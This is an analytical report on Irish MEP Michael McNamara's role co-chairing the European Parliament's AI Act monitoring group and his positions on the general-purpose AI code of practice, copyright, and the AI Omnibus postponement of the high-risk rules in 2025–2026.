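# Michael McNamara's public positions on the implementation and enforcement of the EU AI Act

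## McNamara's role and the law being monitored

Michael McNamara is an Irish politician and barrister who has been a member of the European Parliament for Ireland South since July 2024. He is an independent who sits with the liberal Renew Europe group. In October 2024 he became co-chair of Parliament's working group monitoring the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. In January 2026 he also became a rapporteur (a lead negotiator for Parliament) on the AI Omnibus, a law to amend the Act, according to IAPP's *Irish MEP McNamara tapped AI Omnibus rapporteur*.

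Gript, an Irish news site, describes McNamara as a barrister and former TD (member of the lower house of the Irish parliament) for Clare. He held a seat there from 2011 to 2016 and from 2020 to 2024, according to *Michael McNamara*, a profile from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, and in 2020 he chaired the special committee on Ireland's response to COVID-19. In the European Parliament, he is a full member of the committee for civil liberties, justice and home affairs (LIBE) and a substitute on the committee for industry, research and energy.

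McNamara never voted on the AI Act, which was complete before Irish voters elected him in June 2024. Parliament endorsed the final text on 13 March 2024 and the Council, which represents the member states, did so on 21 May, according to the chronology at European Sources Online. The law came into force on 1 August, a few weeks after he took his seat. His co-chair, the Italian Social Democrat Brando Benifei, had been one of the co-rapporteurs who led Parliament's work on the text.

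Any account that counts McNamara among the Act's makers therefore has the dates wrong. The European Commission and national authorities are responsible for implementing the Act, and the monitoring group oversees their work. Clare FM's local report on his appointment, *Clare MEP To Head Up EU Artificial Intelligence Monitoring Group*, mistakenly said the group had "responsibility for implementing" the Act.

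### What the Act requires, and from when

The Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, classifies AI systems by how dangerous their uses are and bans the most dangerous practices outright. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices. Eight were in the original text, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of online or CCTV images to build facial recognition databases. The AI Omnibus added the ninth.

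High-risk systems are the tier below the banned practices, and companies may sell them if they meet conditions. Examples include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. The Act defines two categories of high-risk system, and the distinction affects when the rules apply. The first is a list of sensitive uses in Annex III. The second covers AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. A third tier is subject only to transparency duties, for instance about machine-generated content, and everything else counts as minimal risk.

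The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT or Gemini, because they have so many uses that they fit badly into a scheme based on use. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from Parliament's research service, explains that some of these models count as posing "systemic risk", for example to democratic processes or public security. A model falls into this class if it reaches a defined level of capability or the Commission designates it. Its provider must then carry out model evaluations and risk assessments in addition to the ordinary duties. Providers can use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply.

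The law did not apply all at once. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, in its original version, ran as follows:

- 2 February 2025: the prohibitions, together with a duty to promote AI literacy.
- 2 August 2025: the duties on providers of general-purpose models. By the same date member states had to name their enforcement authorities and pass laws on penalties.
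- 2 August 2026: most of the remaining rules, including those for the high-risk uses in Annex III and the transparency duties.
- 2 August 2027: the rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products.

Providers of general-purpose models came under the law in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce their obligations or impose penalties until 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a reference site on the law. Providers of models released before August 2025 had until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's amended timeline shows that the AI Omnibus moved the two high-risk dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

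### Who enforces it

National authorities police AI systems, and the Commission, acting through a department called the AI Office, polices general-purpose models.

Each member state must name at least one notifying authority and one market surveillance authority. The notifying authority approves the independent bodies that test high-risk systems before they go on sale. The market surveillance authority acts once a system is on sale. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, it can obtain a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, request corrections and impose penalties, and any person or company with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to it.

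The AI Office alone supervises general-purpose models. The Act's preamble justifies this by the need to make the best use of expertise at Union level. Under the relevant passage, the European Commission's *Recital 162*, the Office should be able to investigate on its own initiative or at the request of a national authority, and companies that build on another company's model should be able to complain to it. The Office's powers, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, include commissioning independent evaluations of a model, with access to its source code, and fining a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

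The national part of the system started late. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities and a single point of contact, but Marcelin reports that by March 2026 the Commission's list had eight contact points out of a possible 27. Even that count may overstate progress, because a version of the list with eight entries marks those of Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain as still awaiting a final national decision. The same version lists the Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment as Ireland's contact.

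At a meeting with national parliamentarians on 15 April 2026, McNamara said that the Act's drafters had deliberately tried to avoid fragmentation, according to *Échange interparlementaire*, Keuten's (2026) record for the Belgian Chamber of Representatives. He called fragmented enforcement one of the weaknesses of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and said that Europe and the companies operating there had suffered from it. The comparison is fair for general-purpose models, which have one enforcer, but less reassuring for high-risk systems. Under the GDPR, national authorities must cooperate on cross-border cases through a set procedure, and a European board can issue general guidance. The AI Act also has a European AI Board, with one representative per member state, but researchers whom Marcelin cites describe its tasks as advice and coordination.

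At the same meeting McNamara asked how far each country had got with its regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting in which companies can test AI systems under a regulator's supervision before selling them. The original calendar required one per country by August 2026, but the Council was by then proposing to postpone the deadline to December 2027. He also asked whether the Act's provisions on sandboxes were workable, and argued that national parliaments should be involved earlier in EU lawmaking because too often they receive laws to carry out while still doubting that they will work in practice. Members of national parliaments were invited because national market surveillance authorities, unlike the Commission, do not answer to the European Parliament, and a country's own parliamentarians are best placed to press its government about a missing authority.

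### The working group

LIBE and the committee for the internal market and consumer protection (IMCO), which had handled the Act together, created the group. Bertuzzi (2024), in *EU lawmakers approve working group to monitor AI law's implementation*, reported the plan for the news service MLex on 26 July 2024. The group was modelled on two existing groups that followed the EU's laws on online platforms, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, and was meant to keep political pressure on the Commission. According to CADE's *European Parliament forms joint working group to monitor AI Act implementation*, the two committees were also concerned about how openly the AI Office was staffing itself and about civil society's role in implementing the law.

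McNamara was an unexpected choice for co-chair. On 14 October 2024, the day LIBE's political groups approved the plan, Bertuzzi (2024) reported that Sophie Wilmès, a former prime minister of Belgium, was "in pole position" to serve alongside Benifei. Two days later, Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *Michael McNamara appointed co-chair of European Parliament's AI working group* that Renew Europe had chosen McNamara, a first-term member, at an internal meeting. McNamara, who was new to the law, represents LIBE, and Benifei, who helped negotiate it, represents IMCO.

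Euronews (2024) reported that the legal affairs committee had asked to join before the group was formally set up. By April 2026, the group also included the industry and culture committees. Javier Zarzalejos, who chairs LIBE, told the April meeting that the group met every month.

The working group's mandate is to monitor and scrutinise how the Act is carried out and enforced, according to Regulamento IA's *Working Group*, a mirror of Parliament's page. The same page says the group first met on 24 October 2024 in Strasbourg. The Commission was due to brief members there on the progress of implementation, according to MLex's *European Commission to brief EU lawmakers on AI Act's implementation progress*. McNamara reported on the meeting to LIBE four weeks later.

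Kroet (2024), in *MEPs Michael McNamara and Brando Benifei picked as European Parliament's AI overseers*, expected most of the discussions to take place behind closed doors, and outsiders have mainly followed the group through the co-chairs' reports to their committees. In December 2024 Benifei told IMCO about the group's discussion of the first draft of the code of practice. On 27 January 2025 he returned with criticisms about a lack of transparency and resources, as reported in Agence Europe's *European Parliament's monitoring groups note lack of transparency and resources*. The European Parliament's page for the group links to recordings of later reports, from December 2025 and February 2026. It also summarises a session in which the drafters of a separate code, on marking AI-generated content, presented their progress, after which Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, set out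 the Commission's Omnibus proposal and discussed it with members.

The record for 4 March 2026 is fuller because the guest, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, published his speech. He is the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, and the Act also makes his office the market surveillance authority for those institutions. In Wiewiórowski (2026), *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*, he told the group that he had written to the institutions before the prohibitions took effect in February 2025, asking them to check their own systems, stop anything unlawful and report back. None reported a prohibited practice, but this is only partly reassuring because the institutions were judging themselves.

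He had also asked them, on a voluntary basis, which of their systems might count as high-risk. The largest numbers were in employment and in freedom, security and justice, and his staff had since visited Frontex, the EU's border agency, and Europol, its police agency. He had set up a separate AI Act unit to keep his two jobs apart, and he credited Parliament's help in the budget procedure for some of its new staff. He was still unsure whether his office had the people and the technology to run a proper sandbox, and a pilot was under way to find out. He ended by calling close cooperation between his office, national authorities and the AI Office "indispensable".

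A session like this informs members and lets them question the person responsible. The group can invite officials, companies, standards bodies and campaigners, and McNamara said in April 2026 that it had heard from all four. Its members can also write letters and make public statements. In July 2025 the co-chairs jointly welcomed the code of practice, though Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice* reported that they "fear for its implementation". Such statements commit the people who sign them but are not positions of Parliament.

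The group cannot open a case, impose a fine or order a company to do anything. The Act gives those powers to the AI Office and the national authorities, and the group cannot compel the Commission to use them. Any influence it has comes from publicity, from the committees behind it, which help write EU law, and from Parliament's say over the budget. The Supervisor's new staff are a small example of that budgetary influence.

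When he was appointed, McNamara told the Clare Echo, in *McNamara appointed co-chair of Artificial Intelligence working group in European Parliament*, that Parliament's role was to ensure that the Commission was "doing what was envisaged when the Act was passed". This modest standard is useful for judging his later statements because it measures the Commission against a text that others had agreed, leaving aside whether the text was right. In the same interview he went further, saying that the group had to monitor the use of AI itself "very closely", which is well beyond what parliamentarians meeting monthly can do across 27 countries. He also said that nobody should abuse the technology, but he expected it to bring large benefits for healthcare and the life sciences.

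McNamara is probably still co-chair in late 2026, but this is unconfirmed. Keuten's report, dated 19 May 2026, names him as co-chair at the April meeting. In October, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) introduced him as rapporteur of the AI Omnibus and quoted him from a plenary debate, where he argued for talking to China about AI. On 10 November he took part in a seminar on chatbots and children, and Renew Europe's *When AI chatbots harm children, who is responsible?* (2026) identified him only as one of the group's Irish members.

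## The code of practice, American pressure and the case for a short delay, 2025

In late February 2025 McNamara spoke at a media conference in New Delhi and gave interviews to the Indian press. The earliest interview, The Economic Times' *EU's AI policy pivot due to overall sense of overregulation* (2025), appeared on 26 February. The Commission had just withdrawn the AI Liability Directive, a 2022 proposal to hold companies liable when their AI systems cause harm. According to Mathew's (2025) digest of the interview, McNamara said that the EU acknowledged a degree of overregulation and that the Commission had a general desire to simplify the AI Act. He described the mood in Brussels accurately, since the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus nine months later, but his remarks are weak evidence of his own opinion of the law.

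He gave that opinion the next day in a speech to the conference covered in *EU's Michael McNamara* (Bose, 2025). He said the Act is not meant to stifle innovation. Europeans use AI much less than the Chinese or the Americans, he said, and part of the law's purpose is to give a reluctant population the confidence to use it. This argument works only if distrust holds Europeans back more than cost or a lack of skills does.

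Much of the speech was about copyright. Authors and journalists cannot find out which works a company has used to train a model, he said, so they cannot claim payment or even check whether their own work is among them. *'Big Tech must pay its fair share', says Michael McNamara* (Fazal, 2025), based on an interview at the same event, quotes him as objecting that others "monetize it without paying a fair share to the original creators". He offered no remedy. In his view, Australia's attempt to make technology companies pay publishers had not entirely succeeded, and the problem needed international cooperation. He also pointed out that AI legislation mainly manages the technology's risks and does not police the unlawful use of data, which amounts to conceding that the AI Act was the wrong tool for his grievance.

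He also had doubts about fines, the standard European remedy. The EU's fines on large technology companies "may seem astronomical", he told Fazal, but it remained to be seen whether they worked. Fines are also the AI Act's main sanction against providers of general-purpose models.

### What the code covers and why it was late

The Act sets out the duties of model providers in general terms. It requires them, for instance, to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but leaves the technical means open. The code of practice fills in the detail. The final version has 40 measures, according to Marcelin and Apraxine (2025), in *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a briefing from Parliament's research service. The European Commission divides it into three chapters:

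- Transparency, for all providers of general-purpose models. They record how a model works on a standard form and give information to regulators on request.
- Copyright, also for all providers. Their web crawlers, the programs that collect training material, must obey machine-readable signals from sites that refuse permission, and must not get around paywalls.
- Safety and security, for the few providers whose models pose systemic risk. They assess and reduce those risks and protect the models against theft and attack.

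A provider that does not sign the code has to show by other means that it complies. The Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, and companies facing a law with no case history had good reason to want both.

In Delhi, McNamara said that following the code would create a presumption of conformity, and in June he again spoke of a "presumption of compliance". Both statements went further than Article 53 of the Act, which lets providers rely on a code to demonstrate compliance but grants the presumption only to those that follow harmonised standards, the technical specifications from Europe's standards bodies. Marcelin and Apraxine expected those standards "in a few years". The AI Office can therefore still find a signatory's case for compliance inadequate.

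Thirteen independent experts wrote the code, and nearly 1,400 people and organisations took part in the first round. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament AI Act working group co-chairs endorsed general-purpose AI code* dates the first three drafts to 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. McNamara complained in a speech in Delhi that participants had very little time to respond, in one case two weeks over Christmas. Bose's report links that period to the first draft, but the dates suggest it was the second. Benifei, his co-chair, had made much the same complaint ten days before the speech, when he told the internal market committee of "serious concerns" about the transparency of training data, according to Agence Europe's *Second version of AI Code of Practice struggles to align*.

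The third draft caused the first open break with Parliament's negotiators. It made it optional for providers of the most capable models to assess several risks to fundamental rights and democracy. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), eight people who had negotiated the Act told Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, that "this was never the intention of the trilogue agreement". Trilogues are the negotiations in which Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle a law's final text.

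The signatories' legal argument was that the drafters had confused two questions: which models pose systemic risk, and which risks the providers of those models must then assess. The first depends on a model's capability or reach. For the second, the Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The signatories also accused the drafters of using a voluntary document to narrow a law that only legislators could change.

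McNamara did not sign the letter. The signatories were Carme Artigas, who had negotiated for the Council under Spain's presidency, and seven of Parliament's negotiators. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reported "seven MEPs", but two of the seven had since left office. McNamara's absence is no sign that he disagreed, because the letter based its authority on its signatories' role in the negotiations, which took place before he was elected.

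The Act required the code to be ready by 2 May 2025, but it was not finished in time. Stieffatre's *European Commission postpones publication of 'General-Purpose AI Code of Practice'* cites sources who said to expect it "before August". Digital companies had lobbied hard against the text, and some of their associations called it an added administrative burden. Campaigners and the Act's negotiators criticised it for making too much voluntary. The US government's mission to the EU had called for the code to be withdrawn.

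### The Irish Times article

McNamara made his fullest statement of the year in *US pressure has complicated efforts to regulate AI*, published in The Irish Times on 24 June 2025. It opens with the AI Action Summit in Paris that February, where US vice-president JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry". McNamara then writes that completing the code of practice had become "a slow-motion tug of war".

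McNamara attributes the article's central claim to unnamed people in Brussels, who he says acknowledge "behind closed doors" that US pressure and nervousness in certain capitals have complicated the work. He presents Poland's call to "stop the clock" on parts of the Act as a sign of that nervousness. He says the call is "widely seen" as an early warning that some governments feared the EU was moving too fast or inviting a trade dispute it could not afford. Poland held the Council's rotating presidency at the time, which gave its call extra weight.

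McNamara's verb, "complicated", is about as strong as the evidence allows. Vance's speech and the US mission's demand show that Washington was pressing, but not that the pressure delayed the code. Europeans also had their own reasons for wanting more time. When ministers met on 5 June, a Czech deputy minister proposed postponing everything not yet in force by two years, according to Andrews, in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*. Spain's minister wanted to align the deadlines without pausing any, and Virkkunen would not rule out postponing some parts if standards and guidelines were late. A few weeks later, Airbus, Mercedes-Benz, Philips and the French AI company Mistral were among the firms asking for a two-year delay, as reported in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *EU unveils AI code of practice to help businesses comply* (2025).

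The rest of the article is mostly about copyright, and the argument is his own. He writes that artists, writers and journalists see companies use their work, without consent or payment, to train systems that can imitate it in seconds. Many of them, he says, had hoped that the AI Act would make companies account for this. He considers news a special case because when publishers lose their revenue, media pluralism is lost too. He cites the Reuters Institute's finding that 7 per cent of people, and 15 per cent of under-25s, use chatbots to find news. Those figures are fairly low, and they do not measure how much income publishers have lost.

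He also reports that the Commission says it is bound by existing copyright law and that the AI Act cannot go beyond the 2019 copyright directive, which has an exception for scientific research. He says this leaves copyright holders with no basis to object to the use of their work, and therefore no basis to ask for payment.

This omits an important provision. The directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of large amounts of material. The exception for scientific research lets universities and similar bodies mine material even if the rights-holder objects. The general exception also covers commercial companies, but rights-holders can opt out of it, and the AI Act requires model providers to respect the opt-out. The Commission appears to have since taken a firm line on this, judging by *Commission states that GPAI models trained without respecting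 rights reservations cannot be deployed within the EU*, from AEPO-ARTIS, a European association of performers' organisations.

In practice, though, opting out is often hard. The usual method is robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which parts of a website to avoid, but it was not designed for reserving copyright and helps only those who control the site. AEPO-ARTIS points out that performers have no say over the data attached to a recording once someone else has released it. McNamara was wrong to suggest that creators have no legal basis to object, but many cannot use their right to opt out, which leaves them little to bargain with.

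The European Commission (2025) answered similar complaints from the French Senate that August. It wrote that following the code helps a provider comply with the AI Act but is no defence against a copyright claim, which rights-holders can still bring in national courts. It had also published a template that providers must use to publicly summarise their training material. This partly addresses McNamara's complaint in Delhi, although the template also protects trade secrets, and a summary may not tell an individual author much. The letter mentioned a review of the copyright directive, which McNamara had said in June was promised for the following year.

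He concludes in the article that Parliament "sits uneasily in the middle". It wants to defend a law it has only just passed, while creators, citizens and governments ask it to fill the gaps at a time when deregulation is in fashion. He credits the Commission with courage for proposing the Act and warns that the code could become "a fragile compromise text". He writes that time to get copyright right was running short, but he proposes no new rule and does not say whether he agreed with Poland about a pause.

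### The retreat in New Hampshire

McNamara answered that question at a policy retreat run by the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard and IAPP in Portsmouth, New Hampshire. The Berkman Klein Center (2024) had announced the retreat for 25 and 26 June 2025, so he spoke there within two days of the article. He said the signs pointed to a pause because companies "need time and need to know what it is they have to adhere to". Duball (2025), in *Navigate 2025*, quotes him as saying that "a delay is acceptable", but that a long one deprives the law "of the momentum it needs to work". He called the Act "very far from perfect" but still a welcome attempt to govern AI.

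McNamara attributed the coming pause to pressure led by the United States and to the Commission's failure to deliver the documents that companies needed. Only the second cause justifies a delay. It was also close to the condition that Virkkunen had set three weeks earlier, so his position was near the Commission's and well short of the two-year delay that Czechia wanted. But he did not say how long a delay would be too long, so almost anyone in the debate could have agreed with him. He also did not say which duties he would postpone.

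The duties for general-purpose models were due to apply on 2 August, and McNamara said that publishing the code before then "looks ambitious now". The code came out on 10 July and the duties applied on time. The case for delaying them was already weak, because providers could not be fined for the first year. Only five weeks remained, and changing the date would have required new legislation, as Kai Zenner, who ran the office of the German member Axel Voss, told Andrews. McNamara's argument applied better to the high-risk rules, whose standards were still missing and which the AI Omnibus later postponed.

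Even talking about a delay does harm. Virkkunen said on 5 June that the uncertainty was already making companies less willing to engage. When McNamara, as co-chair of the group monitoring the Act, told an American audience that a pause was likely and acceptable, he gave companies that had not started preparing another reason to wait. His warning about momentum shows that he saw part of this danger, but he attributed it to the length of a delay rather than the expectation of one.

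At the same session, the panel discussed whether companies could regulate themselves. McNamara said that lawmakers regulate what is "being deployed in the public space", while what people do "in the privacy of their own labs is a different matter". He said that companies' own rules and boards play a role there, as do their close links to national governments.

This is partly true of the Act. Article 2 exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, apart from tests in real-world conditions. The Act therefore largely does not apply to a company experimenting with a model it never releases.

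For the most capable models, however, the duties extend to development. Once such a model is headed for the European market, the required risk assessment also covers risks that arise from its development, and much of that work must happen before release to be useful. Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that signatories of the code also estimate when their future models might cross the highest risk tiers. To make that estimate, a provider has to look at models it has not finished.

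The distinction he drew has since become harder to defend. Jahangir (2026) writes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that incidents involving AI agents have intensified the debate over who is responsible for harm during testing and before commercial release. Jahangir was introducing an interview in which Benifei discusses the gaps left by the withdrawn liability directive. If a system can cause harm outside the company while it is still being tested, where it was running is a poor guide to whether the public needs protection from it.

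### Two reactions to the final code

On 9 July 2025, the day before publication, members from several political groups challenged the Commission over the final text. They protested at "the last-minute removal of key areas" such as public transparency, and at weaker provisions on assessing and reducing risk, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers*. Bertuzzi describes written questions, which the Commission has to answer, while Andrews describes a letter that Voss posted on LinkedIn. They are probably the same text, since the passage Andrews quotes is a question.

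This time McNamara was among them. Andrews names him alongside four members who had also signed in March: Benifei, Voss, Sergey Lagodinsky and Kim van Sparrentak. Voss said the group still believed the code narrowed the Act and created legal uncertainty. The members also asked how the Commission could call the process fair when it had not consulted Parliament on such significant changes, while most providers had "reportedly" seen the full draft.

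The objection about transparency had support outside Parliament. Two days earlier, civil society groups and academics had asked for stronger public disclosure, especially of the documents in which providers explain how they manage risk, according to MLex's *Civil society, academics ask to enhance transparency in EU code* (2025). The complaint about consultation was more political than legal, because the Act has the AI Office and the board of member states oversee the code and gives Parliament no vote on it. It was still reasonable if the companies subject to the rules had seen the text before Parliament did.

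A week later, on 16 July, McNamara and Benifei welcomed the code in a joint statement as co-chairs. Agence Europe quotes them as calling it a "necessary first layer of protection". MLex's *Leading EU lawmakers give blessing to AI Act's code of practice* (2025) adds the phrase "compromise that retains core protections". According to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* (2025), they urged every provider to sign and apply the code in full, said its value would depend on enforcement by the AI Office, and asked everyone involved to resist attempts to dilute it.

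The two statements are compatible as tactics. Before publication there was still a small chance of changing the text, so it made sense to attack the cuts. After publication the question was whether companies would sign, and Meta soon refused. Members who kept calling the code defective would have given other companies a reason to refuse too. Benifei made the connection when he told Andrews that providers had won "important concessions" and so had no excuse for not upholding the code. Only Benifei said this, but McNamara's behaviour is consistent with it.

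The two statements are harder to reconcile as assessments of the text. The July protest said that the code weakened transparency and risk assessment and created legal uncertainty. In CADE's paraphrase, the joint statement said that the code balanced transparency, risk monitoring and fundamental rights, and that signatories could expect early regulatory clarity. A code that falls short of the Act can still be worth having, but it cannot easily give companies clarity while creating legal uncertainty. The co-chairs did acknowledge the lobbying and geopolitical pressure on the drafters, but they seem to have lowered their standard from whether the code matched the Act to whether it was better than nothing. McNamara had promised on his appointment to hold the Commission to what the Act envisaged, and the protest was more faithful to that promise than the joint statement.

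The AI Office and the member states' board judged the code adequate on 1 August, but the dispute over whether it matched the law continued. A member of the European Parliament later complained that the Act requires providers to keep up-to-date information on the energy their models consume, while the code seemed to excuse them in some circumstances. The Commission replied that it could only accept or reject the code as a whole. The member took the matter to the European Ombudswoman, who opened an inquiry and asked the Commission to explain why it could not assess individual parts of the code. A first meeting was to take place by 20 March 2026. The Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* does not name the member.

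## Postponing the high-risk rules through the AI Omnibus, November 2025 to July 2026

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, which would delay the AI Act's high-risk rules, where the case for a delay was strongest. It was one of two bills to simplify the EU's digital laws, and the other dealt with data and cybersecurity. Duball and White explain in *MEPs reach preliminary political agreement on AI omnibus* that lawmakers separated the two to speed up the AI bill, because the rules for the sensitive uses in Annex III were due to apply on 2 August 2026.

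The Commission justified the delay by saying that member states had not put the law into practice and that companies needed time to adapt, according to *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (Armangau, 2025). *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from Parliament's research service, reports that governments were late in naming their authorities and the bodies that assess products, and that companies still had no harmonised standards, guidance or compliance tools for high-risk systems. The bill was also part of a wider campaign to cut regulation, which drew on Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness.

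Harmonised standards translate general duties, such as managing risk, into technical steps. A provider that follows them is presumed to comply with the requirements they cover, a presumption the code of practice does not carry. Without the standards, a provider has to show separately that it meets each requirement. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver the standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to Marcelin's timeline of the Act.

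Besides moving dates, the bill replaced companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI with a duty on governments and the Commission to promote such knowledge. It also let companies use sensitive personal data to find and correct bias in any AI system, not just high-risk ones, and gave mid-sized firms some of the concessions that small ones already had. Niestadt reports that the Commission expected the changes to save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. More than half of that would come from the change to staff training, which was unrelated to missing standards.

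The Commission nevertheless called the amendments "technical in nature" and carried out no separate impact assessment. Agustín Reyna, head of the European consumer organisation BEUC, told Armangau that the proposal could only be read as "deregulation almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech". His claim is too strong as applied to the delay, which European manufacturers also wanted. But "technical" was a poor description of the bill, because it removed duties.

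The main changes to the calendar were these:

| Rules | Original Act | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | Six months after the Commission confirms that standards or other tools are available, and no later than 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after that confirmation, and no later than 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |
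| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |

### McNamara's case for postponement

McNamara became LIBE's rapporteur in January 2026. His counterpart from IMCO was Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP). In a statement that Gript published, he said that amendments had to "genuinely simplify implementation without weakening the Act's core safeguards", and that urgency could not "replace evidence, transparency, or accountability". The second condition was already hard to meet, since the bill had reached Parliament without an impact assessment and the deadline was less than seven months away.

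That spring, McNamara explained his views at greater length in *Legislating in the age of AI*, an article for the Irish magazine eolas. He admits to an "instinctive unease with omnibus legislation". He writes that simplification is often "no more than an attempt to erode protections", and that the changes rest on business concerns, by which he means industry lobbying, instead of impact assessments.

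The way the Commission prepared its proposals is evidence for this suspicion. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) cites an analysis by two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which found that 69 per cent of Commission meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16 per cent with NGOs. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory described one consultation on AI policy with 11 or 12 participants, only one of them from civil society. At another event, the organisers used electronic polls to ask which provisions were unnecessarily costly for industry.

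McNamara still supported the postponement. He writes that the standards were incomplete, the member states were unprepared and "the timelines set were simply not going to be met". According to PPC Land's *EU Parliament committee backs AI Act delay with fixed 2027 deadline*, he and Kokalari called a postponement "necessary" in the explanatory statement to their report because the standards, guidelines, governance and arrangements for assessing products were all late.

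This argument is weaker on standards. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, points out in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* that standards are voluntary and that companies can show compliance in other ways. She considers the member states' delays a more substantial problem, because the law cannot work without national authorities to enforce it. On that view, McNamara was right to want more time, but governments that had missed their own legal deadline were among the main beneficiaries of his argument. He says only that the reason the standards were late is "a separate story in itself", although that reason was arguably central to his role as co-chair of the group that monitors the Act's implementation.

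McNamara distrusts omnibus laws but supports the delay because he treats the dates and the safeguards as separate questions. He holds that the dates had to move because nobody could meet them, and that he had to protect the safeguards as LIBE's negotiator. He writes that transparency and bias detection measures had been "retained and strengthened".

Whether that is true depends on the point of comparison. The original Act requires providers to register systems used in sensitive areas in a public database, even if they have decided that the systems are not high-risk. The Commission wanted to abolish this duty, but Parliament and the Council both restored a simpler version, which is stronger than the Commission's proposal but weaker than the 2024 law. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, a joint analysis with Amnesty International, Access Now and other groups, welcomes the return of the duty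 but objects that providers will have to publish less, which makes it harder for outsiders to check their classifications.

The dates also affect how much protection people get. Under Article 111 of the Act, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply does not have to comply unless its provider significantly modifies it. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply, but not until 2030. Caroli told Soares that recruitment software sold before 2 December 2027 could therefore stay outside the Act indefinitely. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member, called the provision "a loophole" and said it gives companies an incentive to sell the riskiest systems early, because those carry the most obligations.

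The loophole was in the original Act, but the postponement extends it to products sold during sixteen more months. This is the most serious objection to McNamara's position. Missing standards are a reason to let companies comply later, but not to permanently exempt systems sold in the meantime.

Under the Commission's plan, the start date depended on a later decision that standards or other tools were ready. The co-rapporteurs wanted fixed dates instead, as did the Council and CCIA Europe, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google. SME United, which represents small businesses, preferred to wait for the standards. The fixed dates were the latest the Commission's plan would have allowed, so they did not lengthen the maximum delay. They gave companies certainty, but the rules could no longer start sooner if the standards were ready early. McNamara had warned in 2025 that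 a long delay would make the law lose momentum, but he was now arguing for the longest delay possible under the Commission's plan.

### The dispute over regulated products

The two committees adopted the report on 18 March by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. The plenary adopted Parliament's position on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The Council had adopted its position on 13 March with the same dates for high-risk systems, so the two sides agreed on the postponement before negotiations began.

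They disagreed about AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as machinery, toys and medical devices. In March, 48 trade associations wrote to both institutions that companies in these sectors faced "a double or even triple layer of regulation", Duball and White report. The associations wanted each sector's own law, rather than the AI Act, to set the AI requirements.

Parliament's mandate largely gave them what they asked for. The official announcement said that obligations under the Act "can be less stringent" for such products. *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (Caroli, 2026) describes the mandate more bluntly as an attempt to exempt all these sectors from the Act. The Commission would have added AI requirements to the sectoral laws at an unspecified date.

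In an interview that Soares published on 2 April, a week after the plenary vote, McNamara accepted that overlapping rules can be difficult for companies. But he warned that moving AI into sectoral laws could "delay the implementation of harmonized standards in those sectors" and turn out to be deregulation rather than simplification. Lagodinsky called the idea "very dangerous" because the existing product laws have no safeguards specific to AI. Caroli gave the example of a chatbot in a doll that tells a child to do something harmful. She said nobody could hold the manufacturer accountable until legislators updated the law on toys.

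McNamara's point about standards also had support from Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the AI standards work at CEN and CENELEC. In *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, Casovan quotes him as hoping that legislators would make no structural changes to the high-risk rules, because these would "invalidate some of the foundations" of several years' work. If the standards bodies had to start again for each sector, the change would have prolonged the lack of finished standards, which was the reason for the delay.

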